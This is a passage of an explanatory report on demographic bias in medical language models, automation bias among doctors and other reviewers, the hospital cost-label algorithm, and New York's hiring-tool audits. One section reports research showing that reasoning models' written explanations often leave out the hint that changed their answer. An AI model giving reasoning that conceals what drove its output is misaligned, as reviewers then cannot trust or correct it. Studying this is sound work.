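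A changed answer can also be correct. If a patient has lower abdominal pain, changing the patient from a man to a young woman makes a dangerous pregnancy outside the womb possible, and a good model's answer should reflect that. Social details can matter too. A homeless patient with ketoacidosis may have nowhere to refrigerate insulin, which is a reason to offer admission, but a low income does not make the condition less urgent. Clinicians therefore have to decide before the test which details should affect the answer.

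A model that gave every group the same bad advice would get a perfect result on the test, so testers also have to check the answers against doctors' judgement. ChatGPT Health recommended too little urgency in 28 of 32 versions of a case describing a severe asthma attack.

### Typos, tone and gender

People describe the same illness in different ways. *The Medium is the Message* (Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues, 2025) found that typos, changes of tone and changes to gender cues affected the treatment advice models gave. MIT News reports that these changes altered the advice more often for female patients, and that more women were wrongly advised not to seek care.

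In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) later questioned how much such tests reveal about gender. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer in 14.9% of 919 medical exam cases when they swapped the patient's gender, and in 14.1% when they reworded one sentence without changing its meaning. The difference was not statistically significant, so the result does not show that the model was especially sensitive to gender.

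They then re-examined *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), another test by the MIT group, in which a small language model rewrote cases to change the patient's gender or tone. For each rewrite, Yang and colleagues produced a harmless paraphrase that altered about the same share of the text. The original rewrite had a significantly larger effect than the paraphrase in only five of 120 comparisons. All five involved more expressive language and the smaller of the two models tested.

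Testers can't solve this problem by making the model's output repeatable. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) switches off random sampling and attributes any change in the answer to the phrase it added. But a model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt may still change its answer when any phrase is added. Yang and colleagues found that 14 of 24 effects were larger than the random variation between repeated runs, yet 12 of those 14 disappeared in the comparison with paraphrases.

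Their medical experiments were small, with 100 cases in the MedPerturb analysis, so they could have missed a modest gender effect. Their method detected a gender effect in a larger set of professional biographies, where changing a man to a woman made a model slightly less likely to choose "professor" over "nurse". The objection also applies less to Omar's 2025 study, because a general sensitivity to wording would not push nine models in the same direction for the same groups.

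A general sensitivity to wording is still a problem for patients. If one group tends to write more anxiously or in a second language, a model whose advice varies with wording will give that group different advice, even if group membership itself has no effect on the output.

*Sense and Sensitivity*, the MIT group's follow-up, compared ten practising doctors with five models at judging whether patients could look after themselves, needed a visit, or needed a test or referral. The correct answer was the majority vote of three doctors on the original text. GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time on the original cases and the doctors 90.5%. When the researchers made the patient's language more colourful, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10 percentage points and that of Qwen2.5-32B by 16. Changes of gender generally affected GPT-4o, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B less than changes of tone did.

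The rewriting might have changed the medical meaning, so Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the analysis using only cases in which the doctors' majority verdict stayed the same. The doctors' accuracy rose by 0.8 points, while the models' accuracy fell by between 1.3 points (MedGemma-27B) and 14.2 points (DeepSeek-R1-32B). Selecting cases this way partly accounts for the doctors' stability. The models' losses are real, but the study had no matched paraphrases, so it can't separate the effects of tone or gender from those of rewriting in general. The models also recommended unnecessary care more often than the doctors did.

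All five models were old by the time the study appeared in September 2026, so its figures do not describe the latest models.

### Whether newer models have closed the gaps

Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025), in *New Model, Old Risks?*, repeated the Mount Sinai test on GPT-5 with 500 emergency cases and the same 32 labels. GPT-5's answers varied between labels at least as much as those of its predecessor, GPT-4o, and the variation seemed worse on several measures. The paper is a preprint, and OpenAI has since released newer models. *MedQA-MM* (2026) includes a case in which a line about race changed GPT-5.4-mini's diagnosis, but it reports only striking examples, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

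*EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) reports the largest of the 2026 tests. Young and Matthews used records from a Boston emergency department to build 9,346 pairs of cases that differed only in the patient's gender and an invented first name. They asked five models to give each case a triage level from 1 (most urgent) to 5. In a second run, they removed the name, age and gender. The middle two columns of this table are calculated from their results.

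| | Pairs with different levels | Woman rated less urgent | Man rated less urgent | Pairs with different levels after removing name, age and gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 6.7% | 5.0% | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 8.2% | 3.8% | 11.9% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 6.1% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 5.2% | 4.7% | 4.8% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 21.0% | 22.8% | 63.5% |

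After the removal, the two cases in a pair should be almost identical, so most of the differences in the last column are probably noise. Nemotron-3-Super was the least consistent model, but its changes were split almost evenly between women and men. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed its answer about as often with the patient's details as without them. But when given the gender, it rated the woman as less urgent more than twice as often as the man. Counting changed answers would not have revealed this bias. Comparing averages would not have revealed it either, because the shares of women and men placed in the two most urgent levels differed by only 2.4 percentage points.

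Telling the models to ignore demographics did not reliably help. It reduced the imbalance in Gemini-3-Flash, left it almost unchanged in DeepSeek-V3.1, and raised the share of pairs in which GPT-4.1-Nano changed its answer from 10% to 38%. *Demographic Injection in Medical Language Models under Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion Prompts* (2026) found that equity wording in prompts led models to add demographic details that nobody had given. In one case this changed a correct diagnosis of a thyroid disease to a wrong one.

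Removing the details worked well for Gemini-3-Flash, and its agreement with the hospital's triage nurses fell only slightly. But age is often medically relevant, and a patient who asks a chatbot a question will usually mention it. The cases also lacked what a nurse can see, such as how hard someone is struggling to breathe.

ChatGPT Health is the only tool in these studies that the public was already using as a health adviser. Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant effect of race or sex, but their data are compatible with anything from 8 percentage points less undertriage among Black patients to 14 points more. They therefore overstate the result when they describe the tool as resistant to the biases seen in general-purpose models. Reassurance from family or friends had a clearer effect. In borderline cases, it raised the share of changed recommendations from 3% to 13%, although almost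 all the new recommendations were still medically acceptable.

The study's best-known result is that the tool underestimated 52% of emergencies. This figure comes from 64 answers about two conditions, asthma and ketoacidosis, so it does not show that the tool misses half of all emergencies. Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate test with four textbook emergencies, including stroke, the tool made no such errors in 128 answers.

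The researchers made the tool choose one of four letters, and this answer format may also have contributed. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) reports that more natural conversation improved accuracy by 6.4 percentage points in a partial replication, and that every answer about ketoacidosis was then correct. Its second experiment did not support the conclusion that natural conversation solves the problem. Real users may also do worse than the written cases suggest, because people under-report symptoms and misapply good advice, according to research cited by Ramaswamy and colleagues.

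There is no good evidence that the gaps between groups have narrowed in general. Their size and direction vary by model, and none of these tests followed real patients to see whether the advice harmed them.

### What written reasoning leaves out

A language model's explanations can fail to reveal that it advises similar patients differently, even though their fluency makes it seem less opaque than a sepsis score. In the ketoacidosis case, ChatGPT Health gave different advice to patients with the same blood results. It told one Black patient that normal potassium and creatinine levels were reassuring, and told a White patient that even mild ketoacidosis can worsen quickly. Both explanations sound medical and neither quoted passage mentions race, so someone who read only one would have no reason to suspect that the advice differed.

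Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic measured such omissions in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The questions covered general knowledge and science, not patients, and both models are now old, so these rates may not apply to current medical advice. But the results show that a model can give a complete argument without mentioning what changed its answer.

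A language model's written reasoning is more output from the same model, and nothing guarantees that it describes how the model reached its answer. Shapley values are at least calculated by a program from a model's predictions.

Telling a model to work through a case step by step can also make its advice worse. When Young and Matthews did this, agreement with the nurses fell for all five models. The share of pairs given different levels rose for four of them, and in DeepSeek-V3.1 it rose from 12% to 58%.

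Written reasoning is still useful to a reviewer who treats it as a set of claims to check. In the asthma case, ChatGPT Health identified slightly raised carbon dioxide as an early sign of failing breathing, then dismissed it partly because the patient could still speak in full sentences. A doctor can see that this is bad judgement without knowing what produced it. It would also be a warning sign if an argument about urgency mentioned the patient's insurance. But insurance may still have affected the advice even if the reasoning doesn't mention it, so the reviewer has to change that detail and ask again. The experiments in the next section examine whether busy doctors notice such errors.

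### Retesting each version

A supplier may replace a language model a few months after a hospital tests it. The new version may be better on average but worse for one group, as GPT-5 seems to have been on some measures. Omar and colleagues checked for this by changing only the model and keeping the cases, labels and questions fixed. A hospital can do the same if it records the exact version, settings and instructions it tested, and keeps a private set of cases to rerun after any change. The set should include pairs of cases that differ in one detail, paraphrases that keep the same meaning, and exact repeats, so that the hospital can tell bias from sensitivity to wording and from random variation.

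Even the service that runs a model may affect its answers. Young and Matthews ran Gemini-3-Flash on two services and measured its random variation on only one. On that service, the model gave different answers to 0.4% of repeated cases, but they caution that this figure may not apply to the other service.

The number of pairs a hospital needs depends on the size of the bias. With DeepSeek-V3.1, 12% of pairs got different urgency levels, and the woman was rated less urgent about twice as often as the man. A hospital would need about 470 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting an imbalance of that size, and about 3,200 for the smaller imbalance in Gemini-3-Flash. It would need that many again for each type of patient it wanted to check separately, such as people with chest pain. These pairs do not require confirmed outcomes, unlike the records needed to validate a sepsis alert, so the test mostly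 takes computing time and clinicians' time to check the cases.

People who use a consumer tool can't run such tests and may not know when the model has changed. Ramaswamy and colleagues published their results less than seven weeks after ChatGPT Health launched. They tested it at a single point in time and warn that updates may change its behaviour. Someone would have to repeat the test to know whether the tool still advises patients with severe asthma to wait a day or two to see a doctor.

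## Experiments on people who review a model's output

Even a hospital that retests a language model after every update will miss some faults, and it then depends on doctors to notice bad advice. British police likewise depend on officers to reject false matches. EU lawmakers rely on the same safeguard in the AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Some regulators also expect explanations of a model's output to help reviewers find its mistakes. Researchers have tested whether reviewers catch mistakes, and whether explanations help, by giving people advice the researchers knew was wrong.

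### A model that diagnosed pneumonia from age

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published one of the largest such tests in the medical journal JAMA in 2023. In it, 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in the US judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing a patient's breathing to fail. They saw the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes how the team built the faulty model.

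Each clinician assessed two cases alone and six with a model's ratings. The model was reasonably accurate in three of the six, but the researchers had deliberately biased it in the other three, for example so that it rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Half the clinicians also saw a heatmap, a coloured overlay marking the parts of the X-ray the model relied on most. Clinicians working alone were right 73.0% of the time, and the table shows how much the model changed that figure.

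| | Without heatmap | With heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The clinicians had everything they needed to diagnose the patient themselves, but the biased model still made them much less accurate. The fault was visible in the heatmaps, which highlighted bones instead of lungs when the model inferred a patient's age from low bone density. Jabbour says the clinicians were still misled because they had to understand both the heatmaps and what they were meant to communicate.

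The heatmaps reduced the loss by 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). They may have helped somewhat, but even the top of that range is less than two thirds of the original loss. The study used written cases, and other types of explanation might work better. Heatmaps can also add little when the model is good. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* reports that 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% with a heatmap as well. The last gain was not statistically significant.

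These results also show how a hospital could overlook harm to a subgroup. Suppose the model is biased for a tenth of patients and accurate for the rest, and that clinicians react as they did in the experiment without heatmaps. Average accuracy would rise by 0.9 × 2.9 − 0.1 × 11.3 = 1.5 points. The hospital would conclude that the model helps its staff, even though their diagnoses for that tenth of patients had become 11 points less accurate.

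### A price formula that people could read

Cynthia Rudin proposed, as described earlier, using models that don't need post-hoc explanations such as heatmaps. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether people catch more mistakes when they can read the model. In four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a simple formula. Some saw the formula, including the $350,000 it added for each bathroom, and others saw only its predictions. The formula used either two or eight facts about the apartment, but the researchers chose apartments for which both versions gave the same rounded price. Any difference in people's answers therefore came from how the researchers presented the model.

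People who saw the two-fact formula were better at guessing what it would predict. They did not follow it more closely on ordinary apartments, although they would have made smaller errors by accepting its prices.

The researchers then showed participants an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the formula priced far too high. People who could read the formula gave estimates closer to the inflated price than people who could not. The reported test statistics imply a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations (a measure of how much answers varied from person to person) in the first experiment and 0.35 in the second. The effect is modest, but it is the opposite of what advocates of transparency would expect.

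The researchers attribute this result to information overload. People busy with the numbers in the formula may not notice that the apartment is unusual. In the fourth experiment, some participants saw a message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. They corrected the price more, and the difference between the readable and hidden formulas essentially disappeared.

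The participants were members of the public pricing homes, so doctors or loan officers might react differently. The study also contains evidence for Rudin's view, since the researchers knew which apartments the formula would misprice from reading it and seeing the large sum it added for each bathroom. A readable model can therefore help a developer look for faults, even if it doesn't help a user work through a list of cases.

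### Experienced radiologists and trained doctors

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning. The review's clearest example is a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

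| Radiologists' experience | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced readers still got more than half of those mammograms wrong. The comparison somewhat overstates the harm, because correct suggestions may have raised the figures in the first column.

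*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of whether doctors with AI training are still misled by a model's errors. The trial took place in the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan, who had all completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate a language model's answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers had deliberately inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

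Doctors offered error-free advice scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and those offered faulty advice scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points. The second group's score includes three cases in which the advice was sound. If they did as well as the first group on those cases, the errors lowered their scores by about 28 points in each of the other cases. About 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so the average loss among those who read the bad advice may have been larger.

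The trial had no group without AI, so it shows that wrong advice is worse than right advice, but not whether the doctors would have done better alone. Jabbour's experiment allows that comparison for an image model, because it measured the clinicians' accuracy without help.

A language model can also cite sources, which should make its claims easier to check. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors answered medical questions alone and then with a model, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They adopted correct advice 34% of the time when they thought none of its citations supported it and 77% when they thought at least one did. But they resisted incorrect advice only 35% of the time when it seemed to have support, compared with 92% when it didn't. The doctors judged for themselves whether a source supported the answer, so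 those who already found the answer convincing may have been more likely to decide that its sources supported it.

Explanations can still improve the average result. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compared several explanation formats in radiology and concluded that explanations are important for language models to improve doctors' diagnoses. An explanation that makes people more willing to accept advice will raise average accuracy when the advice is mostly right, but it will lower accuracy for patient groups for which the advice is mostly wrong.

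### Evidence that reviewers are less gullible

Doctors sometimes ignore good advice. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors diagnosed written cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without, a difference that was not significant. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors lost most of the model's potential benefit because of how they used it.

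Other studies found little harm from wrong output. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists examined lung tissue with and without a model in a randomised trial. Their accuracy improved with the model more often than it fell. It fell in 0.6% of observations, and only 0.2% met a strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong output. However, the 0.2% is a share of all observations, including the many in which the model was right. If the model had been wrong in 2% of them, one error in ten would have misled the pathologist.

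*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for signs that doctors were copying a chatbot's text in real consultations. A classifier could hardly distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not, which suggests that they weren't adopting its text wholesale. This is reassuring about everyday use, but the study did not test whether doctors would reject a planted error. How far reviewers follow a model evidently depends on the task and on how often the model is wrong.

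### Hiring and lending advice that discriminated

In most of these experiments, the reviewer could in principle see that an individual answer was wrong. Discrimination is harder to spot, because choosing one qualified applicant over another may be reasonable in any single case. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues studied this problem for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*.

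The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany do timed sums and play a game in which players could return borrowed money or keep it. They trained models on the results to predict who would perform well as an employee or a borrower. The "generic" models used gender and nationality, and they strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" models left out both traits.

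In 2023, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. They earned more if the applicant they chose had done more sums or repaid more money. The researchers assigned 460 of them to decide alone, 474 to use a fair model and 477 to use a generic one. The screen showed how each trait counted for or against an applicant. The researchers warned users of the generic model that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

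Professionals who decided alone favoured women and Germans. With the fair model, they no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans. With the generic model, they favoured men and Germans, despite the warning and an explanation that listed gender as a reason. They were just as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one.

Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. Even when the model gave one applicant a clearly better grade, people chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. But the advice still changed which sex they favoured. A model can therefore change how a whole group is treated even when its users overrule it in nearly half of all cases, so a high override rate does not prove that oversight is working.

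Most participants would have earned more money by following the model, which may have made the generic model attractive. In interviews with 13 of them, participants said they put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. The study also used artificial tasks. Leaving gender and nationality out of a model does not guarantee that it is fair, as Amsterdam found.

### Why reviewers miss errors

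A reviewer who sees the model's answer first tends to start from it. In the apartment experiments, people with any version of the formula priced the unusual apartments higher than people with no formula, and the researchers suspect that the prediction acted as an anchor. People also defer more to an output as it becomes harder to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education.

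Checking a model's output requires information that the model did not use. The recruiters and bankers saw the same facts about each applicant as the model did, so they had little basis for correcting it. They told the researchers that they could contribute most by judging qualities that a model cannot assess, but they could not meet the applicants during the experiment. A police officer checking a facial recognition match also has little basis for correcting it until other evidence arrives. A doctor can get new information by examining the patient again, but this takes time.

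Reviewers often face a tight schedule and many cases, according to Ben Green, who studies algorithms in government at the University of Michigan (Hindi, 2025, *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*). *Trust or Verify?*, the protocol of the trial in Pakistan, suggests that long shifts and a feeling of shared responsibility add to the problem. The trial did not test these causes separately. Its doctors had more than 12 minutes per case, longer than many real consultations, so haste alone does not explain their mistakes.

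Some failures would escape even a careful and unhurried reviewer. Suppose a fair hiring model would recommend women in half of all cases, but the model in use does so in 40%. A recruiter who reviews 20 recommendations should expect 8 women instead of 10. Chance commonly moves that number by two or more, so the recruiter has no reason to be suspicious. Over 2,000 recommendations, the expected number is 800 instead of 1,000, a gap that chance would almost never produce, but only someone who combines the results from many recruiters can see it.

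In many systems, the reviewer also sees only the people the model flags. Nurses check patients with a sepsis alert, but nothing prompts them to review the septic patients the model misses. This kind of review can catch a group's false alarms but not its missed cases.

### The case against oversight rules

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, surveyed 40 policies that prescribe human oversight. He argues that people are unable to provide the oversight these policies require, and that the policies make things worse by giving legitimacy to flawed tools. An agency can adopt a model it knows to be unreliable on the grounds that a person makes the final decision. When the model causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame that person, who had no influence over the model's design and little chance of spotting the fault.

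Green instead wants agencies to justify using an algorithm, and to produce evidence that the proposed form of oversight works, before they use it. The public would have a say in whether to approve the algorithm's use.

The Joint Research Centre's results directly support the first objection, and the Commission concedes in its own summary (EU Policy Lab, 2025) that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The second objection concerns how organisations behave, which none of these experiments tested. The British police are an example of such behaviour, since they defended a less strict threshold partly by pointing to checks that inspectors later found inadequate.

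However, people also make errors without a model. Amsterdam's caseworkers were biased before the city had a model, and so were the recruiters and bankers who worked without one. The experiments also mostly tested the simplest arrangement, in which a person reads the advice and then decides. Green's demand for evidence still permits better arrangements that have been shown to work.

### Arrangements that might work better

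Reviewers could record their own judgement before they see the model's. In the third apartment experiment, participants estimated all the prices before they learned there was a model, and the readable formula no longer made them worse at correcting its mistakes. That experiment differed from the earlier ones in other ways, including a shorter training phase, so estimating first may not be the only cause.

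Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested a similar idea on 70 clinicians. In their system, the clinician and the model assess the case independently, and the model then writes a synthesis of both assessments. *AI Consilium* (2026), which summarises the trial, reports that clinicians using the system did better than those using conventional resources, whether the model gave the first opinion or the second. Neither arrangement clearly beat the model alone. Clinicians can therefore do well when they judge first, but the trial does not establish that judging first is better than judging second, or that it helps clinicians reject wrong advice.

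There is more direct evidence for warnings about particular cases. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* gave 72 doctors trained in AI six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half the doctors also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a green, amber or red rating for each case. Three language models from different families supplied the ratings. Doctors who saw the ratings scored 7.6 points higher, though the trial cannot separate the effect of the ratings from that of the benchmark figure.

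Such a light works only if the other models disagree with the bad advice. In Mount Sinai's test of emergency cases, the advice of all nine models shifted in the same direction for the same patient groups, so the light could stay green for discriminatory advice. The message about unusual apartments avoided this problem because it described the case instead of rating the answer. A hospital could similarly warn staff when a patient belongs to a group that was rare in the training data.

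Another approach, called deferral, sends people only the cases where the model is uncertain. Suppose a model is confident in 80 of every 100 cases and right in 95% of those, but right in only 60% of the other 20, while a doctor is right in 80% of both groups. The model alone gets 88 right and the doctor alone gets 80. If the doctor decides the 20 uncertain cases without seeing the model's answer, together they get 76 + 16 = 92. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026), which examines how doctors' and models' errors overlap, cites research that tested deferral on past records. Such tests cannot show how clinicians would behave if they received only the difficult cases. Deferral fails for a subgroup where the model is confident but wrong, unless the rule for routing cases takes group membership into account.

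Training has a mixed record. The 20-hour course in Pakistan did not prevent the loss from faulty advice. A 2014 trial without AI, cited in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, found that strategies meant to make people question their first diagnosis did not reduce bias. Feedback on real mistakes might do more, and the recruiters and bankers complained that they never learned whether their decisions or the model's had been right. But the content of the feedback matters. In the first apartment experiment, participants saw the true price after each of ten practice estimates, all for ordinary apartments. This showed them how the formula performed when it worked, but did not prepare them for the apartment with three bathrooms. A better course would include cases from the groups for which the model is known to fail, but none of these trials tested one.

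Gaudeul and colleagues also propose that organisations monitor when people overrule a model, to detect bias in the reviewers and improve the model, but they did not test this. Suppose a model recommends rejecting 500 men and 500 women, and recruiters overrule it for 60 of the men and 20 of the women. Each decision may have a plausible reason, but the difference gives the employer grounds to compare the files and track how the people it hired performed. An employer that stores only the final decisions cannot tell whether a gap came from the model or from its reviewers. Kaya and Bogers (2026) note that studies comparing the fairness of human, AI and combined decisions in hiring remain scarce.

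## Two audits: a hospital care programme and New York's hiring tools

Someone has to combine thousands of decisions and compare them with other records to find a pattern that no single recruiter or doctor can see. The result depends on which records they use. In 2019 researchers showed that an algorithm used by US hospitals was passing over sick Black patients. They found this by comparing its scores with patients' illnesses as well as with the costs it was designed to predict. New York City has required audits of hiring tools since 2023, but these audits only compare how often a tool selects people from each group, so an employer can publish a good result even if its tool cannot tell which women would do the job well.

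### Sick patients with low bills

Many US health systems offer extra help to patients with complex needs. Places are limited, so the health systems use commercial software to score patients and select those with the highest scores. The software in this case scored about 70 million people a year, according to SCAN Health Plan's *Dissecting algorithmic bias*, slides about the study. The software ranked patients by the predicted cost of their care.

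*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3% for the care programme. The researchers also had each patient's race, costs, diagnoses and test results, so they could check whether Black and White patients with the same score were equally ill. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had more signs of uncontrolled illness, such as high blood pressure.

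The fault lay in the target label, the cost of care. Black patients had less access to care, and untreated illness adds no costs, so the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on them than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions.

In this invented example, a health system spends $2,000 a year on each chronic condition a White patient has and $1,500 on each one a Black patient has. The model predicts every patient's cost exactly, and anyone with a predicted cost of at least $8,000 gets a place in the care programme.

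| Chronic conditions | White patient's predicted cost | Gets a place | Black patient's predicted cost | Gets a place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $6,000 | No | $4,500 | No |
| 4 | $8,000 | Yes | $6,000 | No |
| 5 | $10,000 | Yes | $7,500 | No |
| 6 | $12,000 | Yes | $9,000 | Yes |

A White patient needs four conditions to get a place in the programme, while a Black patient needs six. A validator who compared predicted costs with actual costs would miss this disparity, even after checking Black and White patients separately, because the predictions are correct for both groups. The real algorithm also predicted costs accurately, according to SCAN Health Plan, so it would have passed the same check. The validator could find the fault by comparing how ill patients are at the same score. At a predicted cost of $6,000, the White patient has three conditions and the Black patient has four.

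### From 17.7% to 46.5%

Of the patients the algorithm selected automatically, 17.7% were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that this would rise to 46.5% if patients with equal scores were equally ill. Out of every 1,000 places, 288 would move from White patients to Black patients who were more ill.

The 46.5% comes from a simulation that replaced selected White patients with sicker Black patients below the cut-off until the next pair to be swapped were equally ill. The simulation used illnesses already in the records, whereas a model has to predict them. When the researchers trained a model to predict chronic conditions, 26.7% of its top 3% were Black, compared with 14.1% for a model trained to predict total cost. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026), in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*, therefore overstate what a new label can do when they describe the 46.5% as the effect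 of replacing cost with a closer measure of need.

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* points out that the study covers one algorithm at one medical centre. The study's measure of illness may also be too low for some patients, because a condition appears in the records only after a doctor has diagnosed it. If Black patients saw doctors less often, a count of diagnoses would still understate their need.

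The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. It then worked with the researchers on a version that predicted health as well as cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at equal scores by 84%. The test used stored records, so it doesn't show how many hospitals adopted a corrected version or which patients then got a place in the programme. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (2024) reports that hospitals still had no agreed quantitative method for routinely checking whether models in use produce biased results.

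### The audit in New York's law

Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. It applies to software that scores or sorts applicants for jobs or promotions, if the employer relies on it heavily enough. The employer must have an independent auditor test the tool every year, post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool. The law sets no pass mark, so an employer may keep using a tool that gets a bad result, although other discrimination laws still apply.

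The main figure in the audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. The disparate-impact ratio in the credit study also compares two groups' selection rates. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 100 men and 100 women apply for a job and the tool advances 50 men and 40 women. The selection rates are 50% and 40%, so the impact ratio is 1 for men and 0.8 for women. US regulators use 0.8 as a warning level, but this "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, not the legal test for discrimination. The auditor calculates the ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two.

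The calculation does not use any information about whether the selected people can do the job. Suppose 200 men and 200 women apply, and half of each group would do the job well:

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 200 | 200 |
| Would do the job well | 100 | 100 |
| Selected | 100 | 90 |
| Selected and would do the job well | 80 | 45 |
| Selection rate | 50% | 45% |
| Impact ratio | 1.00 | 0.90 |
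| Share of capable applicants selected | 80% | 45% |

The employer could publish a ratio of 0.90, above 0.8, even though the tool selects 80% of the capable men and only 45% of the capable women. It also selects 45% of the women who would do the job badly, so for women it is no better than choosing at random. *Auditing fairness in clinical AI systems using provenance-based simulation* distinguishes between demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates, and equal opportunity, which requires equal sensitivity. The impact ratio tests only for demographic parity.

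Equal opportunity is hard to test in hiring. An employer learns how well people work only if it hires them, just as a lender learns about repayment only from approved borrowers. The employer could compare the scores of people it hired with their later performance, but it might measure performance by managers' ratings. If managers underrate one group, the test has the same weakness as checking the hospital algorithm against cost.

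Some tools score applicants and let the employer choose a threshold. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median, which may not be the employer's threshold. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 52 men and 48 women score above the median. The impact ratio for women is 0.92. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, the impact ratio for women at that threshold is 0.33.

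### Employers who posted nothing

In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched for audits as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. Among 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to applicants, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024). Of the 267 that were advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit.

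These figures do not show how many employers broke the law. The law applies only if an employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or lets it overrule other conclusions. Two companies can therefore use the same software and only one may need an audit. Employers decide for themselves whether they are covered, and 23 of the 26 that answered the researchers' questions said they were not. This means an outsider can't tell whether an audit is missing or was never required, a situation Wright and colleagues call "null compliance". They also sampled employers that hire Cornell graduates, so the results may not apply to shops or warehouses.

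Of the 386 impact ratios in the audits they found, only nine were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools, possibly most, fall below that level. Some had clients who paid for an audit but did not publish it. Keeping a bad result private can make financial sense, because a rejected applicant could use it in court. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for breaking the city's law at $547,500 a year and note that a discrimination case can cost far more.

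Gerchick and colleagues later collected 116 audits published up to November 2024, and 53% of them included at least one ratio below 0.8. This can be consistent with the earlier study, which had about 30 ratios per report, because many reports will contain a low ratio even if low ratios are rare. Some low ratios will also be due to chance. In a group of 100 applicants with a true selection rate of 50%, the observed rate could be 40%, which gives a ratio of 0.8 against a larger group selected at 50%.

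### Missing applicants and borrowed data

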